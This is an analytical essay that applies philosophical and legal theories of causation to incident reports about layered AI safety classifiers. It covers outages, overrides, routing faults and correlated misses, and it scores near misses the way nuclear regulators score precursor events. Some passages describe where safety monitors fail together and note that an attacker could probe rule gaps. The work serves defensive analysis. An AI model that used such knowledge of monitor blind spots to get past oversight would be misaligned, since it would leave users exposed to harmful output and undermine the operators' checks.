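On Mumford and Anjum's theory, causation is the exercise of powers, such as a fire's power to heat a body. Double prevention consists of powers that go unexercised, and they write that "two failures of causation do not make a cause." One of their examples resembles a disabled classifier. A sprinkler system corrodes, a small fire starts later, and the building burns down because no water comes. On their view, the fire caused the building to burn down. The corrosion helps explain why it burned, because people had reason to expect water, but it was not a cause. They add that if absences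 were causes, there would be endlessly many. The absence of poison would be a cause of a person's surviving a meal, and so would the absence of a man-eating tiger.

Schaffer replies that many ordinary causes work by double prevention. In a cocked gun, a catch called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, the spring uncoils and drives the striker into the cartridge, and the gun fires. The trigger only stops the sear from stopping the spring, and supplies none of the force itself. A bullet through the heart kills in a similar way, by stopping the heart from supplying the brain with oxygen. Someone who denies that double prevention is causation seems committed to denying that pulling triggers causes guns to fire.

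That is a strong argument against a blanket denial. The gap that troubles Mumford and Anjum is also often smaller in software than on a billiard table. Suppose a program releases each answer unless it receives a flag. It checks for a flag, finds none and releases the answer, so the absence of a flag is one of its inputs. Engineers call such a system fail-open. A fail-closed system releases an answer only after the classifier has cleared it, so the same fault would have stopped every answer, including any harmful ones. The harm depended on both the fault and the fail-open rule, and a report that names only the fault leaves out a design choice the operator could change.

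Report writers can also avoid much of the dispute by stating both relations. They can write, "The model wrote the harmful answer in response to the request, and the answer reached the user because the output classifier was down." This is accurate whichever side is right, since Mumford and Anjum agree that a double preventer can explain an outcome.

### Releasing a held answer and never checking it

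In another of Hall's versions of the bomber story, an enemy pilot's plane malfunctions and explodes just before he gets the order to attack. Most people deny that the malfunction caused the bombing, though they agree that the trigger caused the gun to fire. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, explains the difference by timing. The sear was holding back the spring until the trigger interrupted it, whereas the enemy pilot had not begun to prevent anything. Skow counts interrupting a preventer already at work as causation, but not stopping one before it begins. He calls the second kind "blocking", but "forestalling" is less confusing here because classifiers also block.

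The distinction fits other familiar examples. If two pillars hold each other up and someone pushes one away, the push causes the other to fall, because the first pillar was already supporting it. April rain that kept lightning from burning a forest in May did not cause the June fire, because the lightning had not yet prevented anything when the rain fell.

Skow also argues that the usual objections to double prevention apply only to forestalling. For example, in one incident the output classifier flags an answer, the service holds it, and a faulty override releases it. In another, which is a case of forestalling, the classifier goes down an hour before the request arrives. The override acts directly on the held answer, with no gap between them, whereas the outage may happen anywhere. The override also causes an event, because the service changes when it stops holding the answer, but the outage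 leads only to an omission, the classifier's failure to act.

The remaining objection is that double prevention conflicts with the principle that a cause of a cause is a cause. Suppose a software update installs a new classifier and contains the bug that crashes it. The update caused the crash, and the harm depended on the crash, because a working classifier would have blocked the answer. But the update did not cause the harm, since without it there would have been no new classifier. Skow argues that only forestalling can produce such cases, in which one event both creates a threat to an outcome and removes that threat. Anyone who has given up the principle, as Hitchcock and Halpern and Pearl have, will find this less persuasive.

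By Skow's test, the override caused the harm and the outage did not. It is doubtful whether a report should follow this test, because it can count the same crash, with the same result for the user, as a cause in one product and not in another. Suppose a classifier crashes while scoring an answer. If the service withholds text until the score arrives, a crash that releases the answer interrupts a prevention already under way, and so is a cause. If the service shows text while the classifier is still scoring it, the crash forestalls the prevention, and so is not a cause. Skow allows for borderline cases, but this one arises from a common design decision.

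Skow offers a moral comparison in support of the distinction. Shoving away a pillar, so that another one falls on someone's leg, seems worse than intercepting a distant boulder that would have rolled in front of the victim and protected them. He does not rely much on this comparison. His view also implies, awkwardly, that switching off life support causes the patient's death, because it interrupts a prevention, although many people find it easier to justify than giving poison. Skow replies that switching off life support may return the patient to a state in which it would have been permissible to leave them from the start.

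For classifiers, knowledge and intention seem to matter more than timing. An employee who switches off a classifier a minute before sending a dangerous request is no better than one who releases a held answer. The harmful answer would not have reached the user without the override in one incident and the outage in the other, so a report should count both as causes in the sense of dependence.

An override and an outage are worth recording separately. After an override, the log contains the classifier's verdict, so testers know that it would have stopped the answer, but after an outage they have to reconstruct the verdict. An override also releases only one answer, while an outage leaves every request unchecked by that classifier until someone repairs it.

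### When another layer still blocks

Disabling a layer causes harm only if no other layer blocks the request. If Billy shoots down one interceptor but a second one shoots Suzy down before she can bomb the target, Billy has not caused a bombing, because none happened. Likewise, if a fault turns off the output classifier but the input classifier blocks the request, the fault has caused no harm.

Suppose a fault turns off the output classifier in the example pipeline while 1,000 harmful requests arrive. The input classifier still blocks 900 of them. The other 100 lead to harmful answers that reach the user, compared with 20 if both classifiers had been working, so the fault made the difference in 80 cases. In each of those 80, the harm would have been prevented if the input classifier had caught the request or if the output classifier had been on. Both failures are therefore but-for causes,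 and neither team can use the other's failure as an excuse.

If a fault disables the input classifier instead, all 1,000 requests reach the model, and the output classifier misses 200 of the answers, 180 more than usual. If one outage disables both classifiers, perhaps because they run on the same server, all 1,000 harmful answers get out, and 980 of them would have been blocked without that outage. Two separate outages at the same time would have the same result, but repairing either classifier would have been enough to stop the 720 requests that both would normally block. Reports should therefore say whether one fault disabled both classifiers or each failed separately, not just that both were down.

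The same attacker may disable a classifier and then send the request. The attacker is then a cause of the harm on any of these theories, because the request helped produce it. Reporting the two steps separately is still useful, because the developer may be able to stop only one of them.

### How people judge double preventers

Readers of a report have their own intuitions about causation, which psychologists have measured. In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues asked people about a spilled drink. Mike accidentally knocks a bottle, Jack reaches out to catch it, and Peter gets in Jack's way, so the bottle falls. Mike's knock is the productive factor and Peter is the double preventer. The spill depends equally on both, so a simple but-for theory predicts that people will rate them equally as causes.

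The researchers recruited 630 people in the United States and analysed answers from 626. Each person read one version of the story and rated one statement, either that Mike's action caused the spill or that Peter's did, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). In the basic version, both knocks were accidents. In the other two, Peter pushed Jack on purpose, and Jack was either a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach or a slow man who could hardly reach it.

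| Version | Mike (productive factor) | Peter (double preventer) |
|---|---|---|
| Both knocks accidental | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Peter pushes, Jack's catch was likely | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Peter pushes, Jack's catch was unlikely | 0.80 | 0.53 |

People rated Mike higher throughout, which is the usual finding, but the gap shrank when Jack would probably have caught the bottle. The evidence for that change was strong, as the data were 81 times more probable if the change was real than if there was none (a Bayes factor of 81).

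The team recruited 2,100 people for a second experiment with five new stories. (The paper reports excluding 114 people and analysing 2,086, but 2,100 minus 114 is 1,986.) In one story, paperwork always makes James tired in the afternoon, coffee would keep him awake, and a barista in a bad mood secretly gives him decaf. The story's two versions differ in whether James drinks coffee after lunch every day or almost never.

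Across the five stories, people rated the double preventer at 0.82 and the productive factor at 0.67 when the preventer was something that normally happened, and at 0.71 and 0.73 when it was unusual. The overall evidence for this effect was only moderate, with a Bayes factor of about 7, because the stories varied a good deal. With a normal preventer, people clearly favoured the double preventer in four of the five stories. With an unusual one, they favoured the productive factor in one story, the double preventer in another, and neither in a third.

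O'Neill and colleagues explain the results by the alternatives people imagine. Peter's push makes a difference only in situations where Jack would have caught the bottle, and people think of those situations more readily when they would expect him to catch it. The results are hard to explain if people judge causes only by production, because Jack never touched the bottle. Two mathematical models based on imagined alternatives also fitted the average ratings well, but their many adjustable parameters in the second experiment probably made them look more accurate than they are.

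No one in these experiments judged a classifier. But if an output classifier usually blocks harmful outputs, a crash is abnormal, so readers will probably see the crash as a major cause, perhaps more so than the request. They may blame the same crash less if the report describes the classifier as unreliable, which is a reason to give its measured miss rate instead of an adjective.

### Two recent definitions, and a router

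Philosophers and computer scientists have kept looking for a definition of causation that gives the right answer in all these cases. The switch case has been particularly difficult. A train approaches a fork, and someone flips a switch that sends it down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. Most people deny that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive.

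A pipeline has the same structure if a router sends each answer to one of two classifiers and both would have blocked it. Let S = 1 if the router picks the first classifier and 0 if it picks the second. Let K₁ and K₂ be 1 if the first and second classifiers would block the answer. The answer is blocked (Y = 1) according to

Y = S × K₁ + (1 − S) × K₂

With S, K₁ and K₂ all equal to 1, the choice of classifier made no difference. But under both Halpern-Pearl definitions, the router's choice is a cause of safety if the causal model also has a variable for whether each classifier actually blocked. We can then hold fixed that the second classifier didn't block, imagine that the router hadn't picked the first, and conclude that nothing would have blocked the answer. The same step correctly gave the input classifier credit in the sequential pipeline, so we can't simply forbid it.

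Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, start from a causal model with some of the facts removed. On their definition, an event c is a cause of e if it meets three conditions:

- Both c and e happened.
- Some selection of the actual facts leaves it open whether e happens, and adding c to that selection makes e happen. This must remain true whichever other actual facts one holds fixed.
- No selection of the actual facts without c both leaves e open and makes e happen once one supposes that c did not occur.

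If we know only that a harmful answer was on its way and that a working output classifier would have blocked it, we can't tell whether harm occurred, because we don't know whether the classifier was on. Once we add that a fault disabled the classifier, harm follows. The absence of the fault could not have brought about the harm in the same way, so the fault is a cause.

The router's choice fails the last condition. If one holds fixed only that the first classifier would block, picking that classifier makes the answer safe. But if one holds fixed only that the second would block, not picking the first also makes the answer safe. Since the choice and its opposite lead to safety equally well, the choice is not a cause.

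Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, reach the same verdicts by testing for dependence and production together. Under their definition X = x causes Y = y if there is an alternative value x′, together with a (possibly empty) set of other variables that would not change if X became x′, such that:

- Changing X to x′ and giving those other variables suitable values would change Y, and no smaller part of these changes would do so.
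- Some path leads from X to Y on which every intermediate variable changes too and is itself a cause of Y = y. If X acts on Y directly, this condition holds automatically.
- If X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

Their example of double prevention is a fighter that shoots down an interceptor. The shot removes the interceptor, its absence lets the bomber through, and the bomber destroys the target. Each step, including the shot, is a cause of the destruction, and the fault in the pipeline is a cause for the same reason. This concept of production is broader than Hall's because an absence can be a link in the chain. Andreas and Günther also describe their theory as one of production and count double prevention as causation. They admit, however, that it is incomplete because it does not distinguish events from absences, the distinction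 that matters to Hall and to Mumford and Anjum.

The router's choice fails Lee and Bareinboim's third condition. Picking the second classifier would have met the first two conditions equally well, so neither choice is a cause of the user's safety. The router would be a cause of harm, though, if it picked a classifier that missed when the other would have blocked, because a different choice would have kept the user safe.

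Both definitions also give the right answer about the update that installed a classifier and crashed it. This case has the same equations as the boulder and the hiker. If the causal model includes a variable for whether the new classifier is present, the Halpern-Pearl definitions make the update a cause of the harm. They treat the boulder the same way when the model includes a variable for whether it is near the hiker.

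| Case | Halpern-Pearl definitions | Andreas and Günther | Lee and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault disables a classifier that would have blocked, and harm follows | cause | cause | cause |
| A router picks one of two classifiers that would both block | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| An update installs a classifier and crashes it, and harm follows | cause | not a cause | not a cause |

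The sequential pipeline is a harder test, because the input classifier's block should count as a cause even when the output classifier would also have blocked. It does under Andreas and Günther's definition, but under Lee and Bareinboim's the result depends on the causal model. They observe that when a backup doesn't act because a first event has already occurred, the case can have the structure of a switch, and the first event then doesn't count as a cause. That happens in the pipeline if the analyst treats the output classifier's readiness to block as a fixed background condition, just as the fielder in front of the brick wall didn't count as a cause when the analyst treated the wall as fixed. If the output classifier's readiness is a variable that could have been different, as in the equation B₂ = M₁ × (1 − M₂), the input classifier's block is a cause.

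## When the same classifier is put out of action twice

Two faults can disable the same classifier at once. Suppose a router fails to send it a harmful answer, a bad update has also left it unable to recognise harmful answers, and the answer reaches the user. Repairing either the router or the classifier alone would not have stopped the answer, so neither fault passes the but-for test. Yet something clearly went wrong and needs fixing. Lawyers know this pattern from a long dispute about a rental car.

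### The rental car

In the version that lawyers and philosophers now discuss, a company rents out a car without repairing its defective brakes. The driver, who doesn't know about the defect, never tries to brake, and the car hits a pedestrian. The brakes would not have worked if the driver had pressed the pedal, and the driver would not have used them even if the company had repaired them. The accident depends on neither failure, even though a driver who used working brakes would have stopped in time.

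In the real case, a pedestrian named Adams sued the rental company. According to Sayre's opinion in *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), the evidence about whether the brakes were defective was in "irreconcilable conflict", and some of it suggested that the driver had sped over a crowded crossing without trying the brakes. The Supreme Court of Alabama reversed the judgment because the trial judge had refused to give the jury two instructions that this evidence supported. The court never found that both failures had occurred. *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, by the law professor David Fischer (1992), describes the court as clearing the company because the company's negligence did not cause the accident. *Rethinking the Saunders braking case* (Wright, 2025) calls the usual account of the decision a mistake, one that Wright admits having made too.

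The hypothetical remains in use despite the mistake because the pattern is common. For example, a manufacturer leaves a warning off a label that the user doesn't read. Courts have decided such cases inconsistently. In one that David Fischer discusses, a manufacturer sold a prefabricated fireplace with confusing instructions and failed to supply an addendum that clarified them. A carpenter installed it wrongly, without reading most of the instructions, and the house caught fire. The court in effect applied the but-for test only to the manufacturer. It cleared the manufacturer because the carpenter would not have read the addendum, but held the carpenter liable for not reading the instructions, although reading inadequate instructions might not have helped either.

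### Why a symmetric model treats both failures alike

The philosopher Enno Fischer, in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, represents the rental car with four variables:

- RB = 1 if the company repairs the brakes
- AB = 1 if the driver applies the brakes
- BO = 1 if the brakes operate
- PH = 1 if the car hits the pedestrian

The brakes operate only if the company has repaired them and the driver applies them, so

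BO = RB × AB

PH = 1 − BO

In the accident, RB and AB are both 0. Changing only one of them to 1 leaves BO at 0 and PH at 1, but changing both to 1 prevents the accident.

As with two classifiers that block in parallel, each failure is a cause under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition and only part of one under the modified definition. Whichever definition one prefers, it has to treat the company and the driver the same way. Swapping RB and AB leaves the equations unchanged, and these definitions use only the equations and the actual values. (Some other definitions also consider which values are normal, so they could separate the two.)

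Anyone who thinks the driver was the real cause will object that the answer was built into the model. Enno Fischer anticipates this objection and doesn't claim that the model can settle the matter. The model is useful because it shows that the objector still needs evidence of some fact about the car, the driver or the company that would make the equations asymmetric.

### Wright's two answers

Richard Wright, a legal scholar, has for decades defended a different test, known as the NESS test. It builds on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré and counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have burned down alone, the test counts both as causes, because each was a necessary element of a sufficient set that included the oxygen and the weather but not the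 other fire.

Both failures in the rental car case also seem to pass the test. Hart and Honoré count both omissions as causes in a similar example, where X and Y must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire and neither does. Wright, however, argued in 1985 that only the driver's failure was a cause, because defective brakes have an effect only if someone tries to use them. David Fischer replied with the reverse argument that failing to press the pedal has an effect only if the brakes work, and these didn't, so only the company's failure was a cause. The test gives no grounds for choosing between the two arguments.

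In 2011 Wright argued for the same conclusion from the order of events in braking. The driver presses the pedal, fluid carries the pressure to the brake cylinders, and the pads slow the wheels. Here the process stopped at the pedal, before the stage at which the defect would have mattered.

Wright later reversed his position. *Causation (Contribution) and the 'No Worse Off' Limitation on Liability* (Wright 2022) argues that the analysis of a failed process should focus on the point at which it "irretrievably failed". As Wright put it in 2025, "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process." The brakes were already defective when the driver failed to use them, so on this view the defect was the cause and the driver's failure was not.

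Enno Fischer rejects both answers. Wright compared the driver to a fielder who catches a ball before a second fielder can. Fischer thinks the defective brakes are more like a brick wall behind the fielder, since it isn't realistic to suppose they would have worked. The wall comparison doesn't support the later view either, because nobody says the wall protected the window when a fielder caught the ball first.

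These objections depend on intuitions about walls, which people don't all share. A stronger argument comes from trying to build a model in which the driver's failure preempts the company's. Such a model needs a variable that one can hold at its actual value to reveal the dependence, as B₂ did for the sequential pipeline. Enno Fischer tries BF, which is 1 if the brakes fail in use:

BF = (1 − RB) × AB

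PH = 1 if BF = 1 or AB = 0, and 0 otherwise

Nobody used the brakes, so BF = 0. Holding BF at 0 and changing AB to 1 prevents the accident, so the driver's failure is a cause under the modified definition. The company's failure is not even part of a cause. But the model gives this result only because it counts the brakes as failing only when someone presses the pedal, which is odd, since they were broken all along. It also links the driver's inaction directly to the accident, and no mechanism seems to correspond to that link, since pressing the pedal can stop a car only through the brakes. Swapping RB and AB in these equations would give Wright's later answer, but the model would be equally artificial.

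### Settling the matter by policy

David Fischer concludes from the failure of these tests that such cases depend on policy, or on intuitions about causation that no mechanical test captures. Courts have already made a policy choice about merging fires. When two careless people each start a fire, courts hold both liable, so that neither can use the other's negligence as a defense. Some writers on tort law would also hold both the company and the driver liable, though they concede that neither failure passes the normal tests of causation.

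Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that what caused an injury depends on the laws of nature, while who should answer for it is a question of justice, and that using the word "cause" for both confuses them. In their view, fairness belongs in separate limits on liability. One is the "no worse off" limit, under which, in Wright's 2022 account, defendants don't have to pay for damage that would have happened even if nobody had acted wrongfully. It wouldn't excuse either party here, because the car would have stopped if both had done what they should.

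A red team can separate fact from policy more easily than a court, because it doesn't have to award damages. It can report that neither repair alone would have prevented the harm and that both together would have. The operator can then decide which team should be held responsible for the harm. Both faults need fixing in any case, so listing both has little downside.

### The unrouted and misloaded classifier

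Suppose the output classifier in the example pipeline checks only the answers that a router sends it. A mistake in the routing rules means that the router sends it nothing. Separately, an update has loaded the wrong model file, and the classifier would now score every answer as harmless. Let F = 1 if the router forwards the answer and L = 1 if the right file is loaded. For a harmful answer that the classifier would block in working order,

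M₂ = 1 − F × L

H = M₁ × M₂

In the incident, the input classifier misses the request (M₁ = 1) and F and L are both 0, so the harmful answer gets out. Changing only F or only L would not prevent this. The two faults are related in the same way as the driver's failure and the company's.

The input classifier's miss, by contrast, is a but-for cause, since a block there would have kept the user safe. An investigator who tests each failure separately will therefore find only one but-for cause, and might attribute the whole incident to the input classifier, the only component that was working normally. The investigator can avoid this mistake by considering the output layer as a whole. If M₂ had been 0, the user would have been safe, so that layer's miss is also a but-for cause. The investigator can report this first, then explain that the layer had two faults, each enough to disable it.

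If 1,000 harmful requests arrive while both faults are present, 100 lead to harm, the same number as with either fault alone. Repairing only the routing or only the file therefore leaves that number unchanged, but repairing both reduces it to 20.

Wright's arguments are hard to apply here. Forwarding comes before scoring, so the routing fault is the cause by the 2011 reasoning. By the 2022 reasoning, the cause is whichever fault came first. If an engineer wrote the bad routing rule in March and a colleague loaded the wrong file in April, the cause is the rule, but it would be the file if the dates were swapped. The operator would have to make the same two repairs either way. It is also unclear when a software process has failed "irretrievably", since the engineers could have corrected either fault at any time before the answer went out.

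Ordinary misses can produce this pattern without any fault. In the earlier example of a routed pair with miss rates of 10% and 20%, 280 of 1,000 harmful requests get through. The screen alone is responsible for 80 of them and the second stage alone for 180. For the remaining 20, the screen failed to forward a request that the second stage would have missed anyway, so neither failure is a but-for cause.

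### Evidence that would break the symmetry

The simplest way to break the symmetry is to show that one of the failures didn't happen. The real dispute in the Alabama case was whether the brakes were defective at all. Testers should check which classifier file was loaded when the answer went out, and whether that file really would have missed the answer.

David Fischer points out that it is hard to prove an omission was a cause, because one has to work out the effects of an action nobody took. If a railway runs a steam engine without a spark arrester and a fire starts, a court has to judge whether an arrester would have caught that spark. This is easy if arresters stop 99.9% of sparks and much harder if they stop 70%. Testers are usually better placed than a court because they can load the right classifier file, run it on the saved answer and see whether it blocks that answer.

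The symmetry also breaks if one party had another way to prevent the harm. Enno Fischer supposes that the driver could have steered away from the pedestrian. The driver's action now has three values: DA = 0 for doing nothing, 1 for braking and 2 for steering away. The equations become:

BO = 1 if RB = 1 and DA = 1, and 0 otherwise

PH = 0 if BO = 1 or DA = 2, and 1 otherwise

Steering away would have prevented the accident whatever the state of the brakes, so the driver's inaction is a but-for cause. Under the modified definition, the company's failure is no longer even part of a cause. (Under the 2005 definition it still counts, because the accident would have depended on it if the driver had braked.)

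A router might similarly be able to withhold any answer that it doesn't forward. If so, the harm depends on the router releasing the answer unchecked, and the people who loaded the wrong file had no comparable way to stop it. The report should attribute the harm to the router's failure to withhold the answer, since forwarding it would still have achieved nothing.

Finally, one failure may have caused the other. If a warning that the brakes were broken led the driver not to brake, repairing them would also have changed the driver's behaviour, so the company's failure is a but-for cause. Wright's 1985 argument made an exception for drivers who knew about the defect. Many routers check whether a classifier is healthy and stop sending it traffic if it isn't. If the wrong file made the classifier fail such a check, then F = L, and loading the right file would also have restored the routing. The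 wrong file is then a but-for cause, and one repair is enough.

People's intuitions can point to a hidden link of this sort. Enno Fischer describes a painter who throws a spray can into the rubbish without reading its label, and the can explodes when the rubbish burns. The label warned conspicuously about fumes but not about fire. Most people who judged this case thought the missing warning mattered more than the painter's failure to read. This would be surprising if the case had the same structure as the rental car case. But a conspicuous warning about explosions might have caught the painter's eye, in which case the manufacturer's failure helped to cause the painter's. When colleagues insist that one of two apparently equal faults was the real cause, it is worth asking whether they know of a connection that the model leaves out.

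### Two layers that both miss

The pattern is different when two separate layers both miss. Wright contrasts the rental car with a Florida case in which a jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a crash. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone and didn't brake. Tesla's design let the driver override the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. Assuming that an attentive driver would have had time to stop, Wright counts both the driver's inattention and Tesla's failure to make the car stop as but-for causes. Either the driver's braking or the automatic braking would have been enough to stop the car.

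The classifiers in the example pipeline are redundant in the same way, because a block by either one keeps the user safe. But each block requires both routing and loading. The table uses 1,000 harmful requests to compare the two faults in the output classifier with separate outages of the input and output classifiers.

| Repairs made | Harmful answers when the output classifier is unrouted and misloaded | Harmful answers when both classifiers are down |
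|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| One | 100 | 100 or 200, depending on which classifier is repaired |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

If a report treats the routing fault and the loading fault as two layers that both missed, it will state that either repair would have been enough. The operator may then correct only the routing rule and close the incident, and harmful answers will get out at the same rate as before. A report that applies the but-for test to each fault separately makes the opposite mistake and finds that neither caused the failure. The routing team can correctly say that the classifier would have missed the answer anyway, and the team that loaded the file can correctly say that the classifier would never have received it, so neither team has a reason to fix anything.

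In a 2021 dissertation on actual causation, Enno Fischer sorts causes partly by how many interventions are needed to prevent their effects. One intervention is enough if the effect simply depends on the cause, but other kinds of cause need at least two. Testers who try one repair at a time may therefore see no improvement and wrongly conclude that they are looking at the wrong faults.

A better procedure is to repair everything, confirm that the pipeline blocks the saved request, and then put the faults back one at a time. If each fault alone is enough to let the harmful answer through, the operator has to fix both. If the pipeline still blocks the request with either fault alone, the faults are in layers that back each other up, and one repair would have prevented this harm.

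## How serious a miss is when another layer catches the request

In a near miss, the input classifier's miss causes no harm, but it still matters because it leaves only one layer to stop a harmful answer from reaching the user. The miss adds little risk if that layer catches 999 of every 1,000 harmful answers that reach it, but a lot if it catches only one in five. So to judge a near miss, a tester has to estimate how likely the remaining layers were to miss as well.

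### The margin that remains

The number to estimate is the conditional probability that the output classifier misses a harmful request given that the input classifier has missed it, P(M₂ = 1 | M₁ = 1). This equals the share of harmful requests that both classifiers miss divided by the share that the input classifier misses. In the example pipeline, the output classifier misses 20 of the 100 requests that the input classifier misses, so the probability is 0.2.

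The output classifier's overall miss rate is also 0.2, but the two numbers are equal only because the example assumes independence. The overall rate is an average over all harmful answers, including answers to requests that the input classifier would have blocked. Requests that get past the input classifier may be harder than average for the output classifier too, for instance if both classifiers learned from the same examples and those examples left out a subject.

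The correlation between the misses, ρ, measures this overlap. M₁ and M₂ are 0 or 1, so their averages are the miss rates p₁ and p₂, and the average of their product is the share of requests that both miss. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is P(both miss) − p₁p₂. A variable that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so rearranging its definition gives the earlier formula for the joint miss rate:

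P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Dividing by p₁ gives the chance of harm after the first layer misses:

P(M₂ = 1 | M₁ = 1) = p₂ + ρ√(p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − p₁)/p₁)

Neither formula assumes anything about how the classifiers work. With the example's miss rates, the second comes to 0.2 + 1.2ρ.

| Correlation | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | Near misses by the input classifier per 1,000 | Chance of harm after the input classifier misses |
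|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 0.67 (the maximum) | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |

Each classifier has the same miss rate in every row. A developer who tests them separately would therefore get identical results for a pipeline that lets through 20 harmful requests in 1,000 and for one that lets through 100.

Near misses also become rarer as the pipeline becomes more dangerous, because more of the input classifier's misses end in harm. Fewer near misses are good news only if the number of harmful answers hasn't risen. A red team can count both, since it wrote the requests and knows which were harmful. An operator watching live traffic sees the near misses as output blocks, but the log doesn't mark the harmful answers that both classifiers missed.

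For a report, the conditional probability is easier to read than the correlation. At these rates, a correlation of 0.5 means that four in five of the input classifier's misses lead to harm, which readers could easily underestimate from the correlation alone. The conditional probability also depends on which layer missed. In a parallel pipeline with the same correlation, the input classifier misses 40% of what the output classifier misses, so a miss by the output classifier is half as serious as one by the input classifier.

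### How much real layers overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for safeguards on AI agents, which act through software tools. The safeguards check each proposed action, such as deleting a database, before it runs. Yang's test set included 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

Two of the safeguards were language models acting as judges, and each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. This actually happened 5.2% of the time, or on 29 actions. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it 49% of the time, almost five times its overall rate.

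A fixed list of text-matching rules, another safeguard, missed 13.4% of the actions. One of the same judges missed seven of the 75 actions that the rules missed, or 9%, which is about its usual rate. Together, the rules and the judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. So on this test set, a miss was far more serious when a judge backed up another judge than when a judge backed up the rules.

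A backup layer's score can improve without reducing the danger. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% on a stricter count of misses, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

Yang does not conclude that the rules and the judges fail independently, because most of the comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a moderate association. The actions also came from fixed test sets, and nobody adapted them to get past the safeguards. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-related actions that the default rules didn't cover. An attacker who knew the rules could look for such gaps.

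### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Nuclear engineers deal with a similar problem. A reactor has several backup systems, so most equipment failures do no damage, but some come much closer to causing it than others. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to score such events. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally defines a precursor as an event that carried at least a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the reactor's core, or that raised the chance by at least that much. A "significant" precursor has a chance of at least one in a thousand.

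The most serious event on the NRC's list is a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to a tray of cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, but operators cooled it with other equipment and the core survived. The NRC estimates that the event had a 40% chance of causing core damage.

Analysts treat the observed failures as failures but assign everything that worked its usual chance of failing. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for these analysts, calls this the "failure memory approach". If they only replayed what happened, the score would be zero, because the core was not damaged.

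For a near miss in the example pipeline, there are three ways to treat the two verdicts:

- Keep both as they happened, and the chance of harm is 0 for every near miss.
- Return both to their usual rates, and it is 0.02, the same as for any harmful request.
- Keep the miss and return the block to its usual rate, and it is 0.2.

Only the third uses the information that a layer failed without also assuming that its backup was bound to work.

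The NRC also raises the backup's failure rate. Its worked example has three emergency diesel generators, any one of which is enough. Each has a 2.7% chance of failing while it runs. The example uses past failures to estimate how often one cause disables two or three together. Before anything has failed, the chance of losing all three through a combination of failures that involves a shared cause is 1.049 × 10⁻⁴, about one in 9,500. Once one generator has failed, the chance of losing the other two in this way rises to 3.914 × 10⁻³, about one in 260. If the other two could fail only independently, the chance of losing both would be about one in 1,400.

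The NRC makes this adjustment because a failure is evidence about its cause. Poor maintenance that ruined one generator may have affected the others. Similarly, a miss by one classifier is evidence that the request may be difficult for the next one, and ρ in the formula represents this effect. An analyst who records the input classifier's miss but leaves the output classifier's probability of a miss at its usual 0.2 has made only half of the NRC's correction. At a correlation of 0.5, the full correction raises that probability to 0.8.

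Plant operators and the NRC often disagree about how serious a failure is when the backup works. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* describes operators' considerable efforts to show that a failure was isolated, often by testing the backup successfully afterward. The NRC doesn't accept such a test as a reason to lower the score. Even after the adjustment for common-cause failure, a shared failure is unlikely, so the backup will nearly always pass whether or not the two machines share a weakness. The NRC admits that its method can overstate or understate the risk, and describes it as a policy choice until better methods exist.

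The argument against counting successful tests is weaker for classifiers. At a correlation of 0.5, the output classifier catches 20% of what the input classifier misses, compared with 80% if the misses are independent. One catch is four times as likely under independence, and five in a row are about a thousand times as likely. Testers can also run hundreds of trials cheaply, which nobody can do with diesel generators. They should learn from repeated successes, provided that the trials resemble the attacks they are worried about. But a few successes leave a lot of doubt. If the output classifier has caught ten out of ten, its true miss rate on such requests could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After 100 out of 100, the limit is about 3%.

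The NRC also scores periods when equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, by calculating how much the outage raised the chance of core damage. The same calculation works for the output classifier. In the example, an outage of that classifier adds 80 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests. If about 50 harmful requests would normally arrive during the outage, the expected number of extra harmful answers is four, even if no harmful requests happened to arrive.

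Overlapping faults need particular care. In one of the NRC's examples, a reactor shuts down, all the systems it needs work properly, and a backup cooling pump isn't needed. Twenty days later the pump fails a test, and investigators find that it would not have worked during the shutdown either. The NRC includes the broken pump when it scores the shutdown. Similarly, an input classifier might block a request on Monday, and engineers might discover on Friday that the output classifier had been down all week. Monday's log would contain an ordinary block, but no other classifier was available to catch the request if the input classifier had missed it.

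### Why "the other layer caught it" is not a guarantee

One might object that classifiers differ from diesel generators because they normally give the same text the same score each time. An output classifier that blocked an answer once will therefore block it again, so it seems wrong to give it a 20% chance of missing that exact text.

The objection is correct about that text, but a report usually covers more than one. The same request can produce a different answer next time. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with the model set to choose the most likely next piece of text at every step, which should make its answers repeatable, but 6.3% of the responses differed. Tiny differences in how the computer grouped its calculations had changed the model's choice between nearly equal options. Services that choose words partly at random will vary more. The output classifier may catch one version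 of an answer and miss another.

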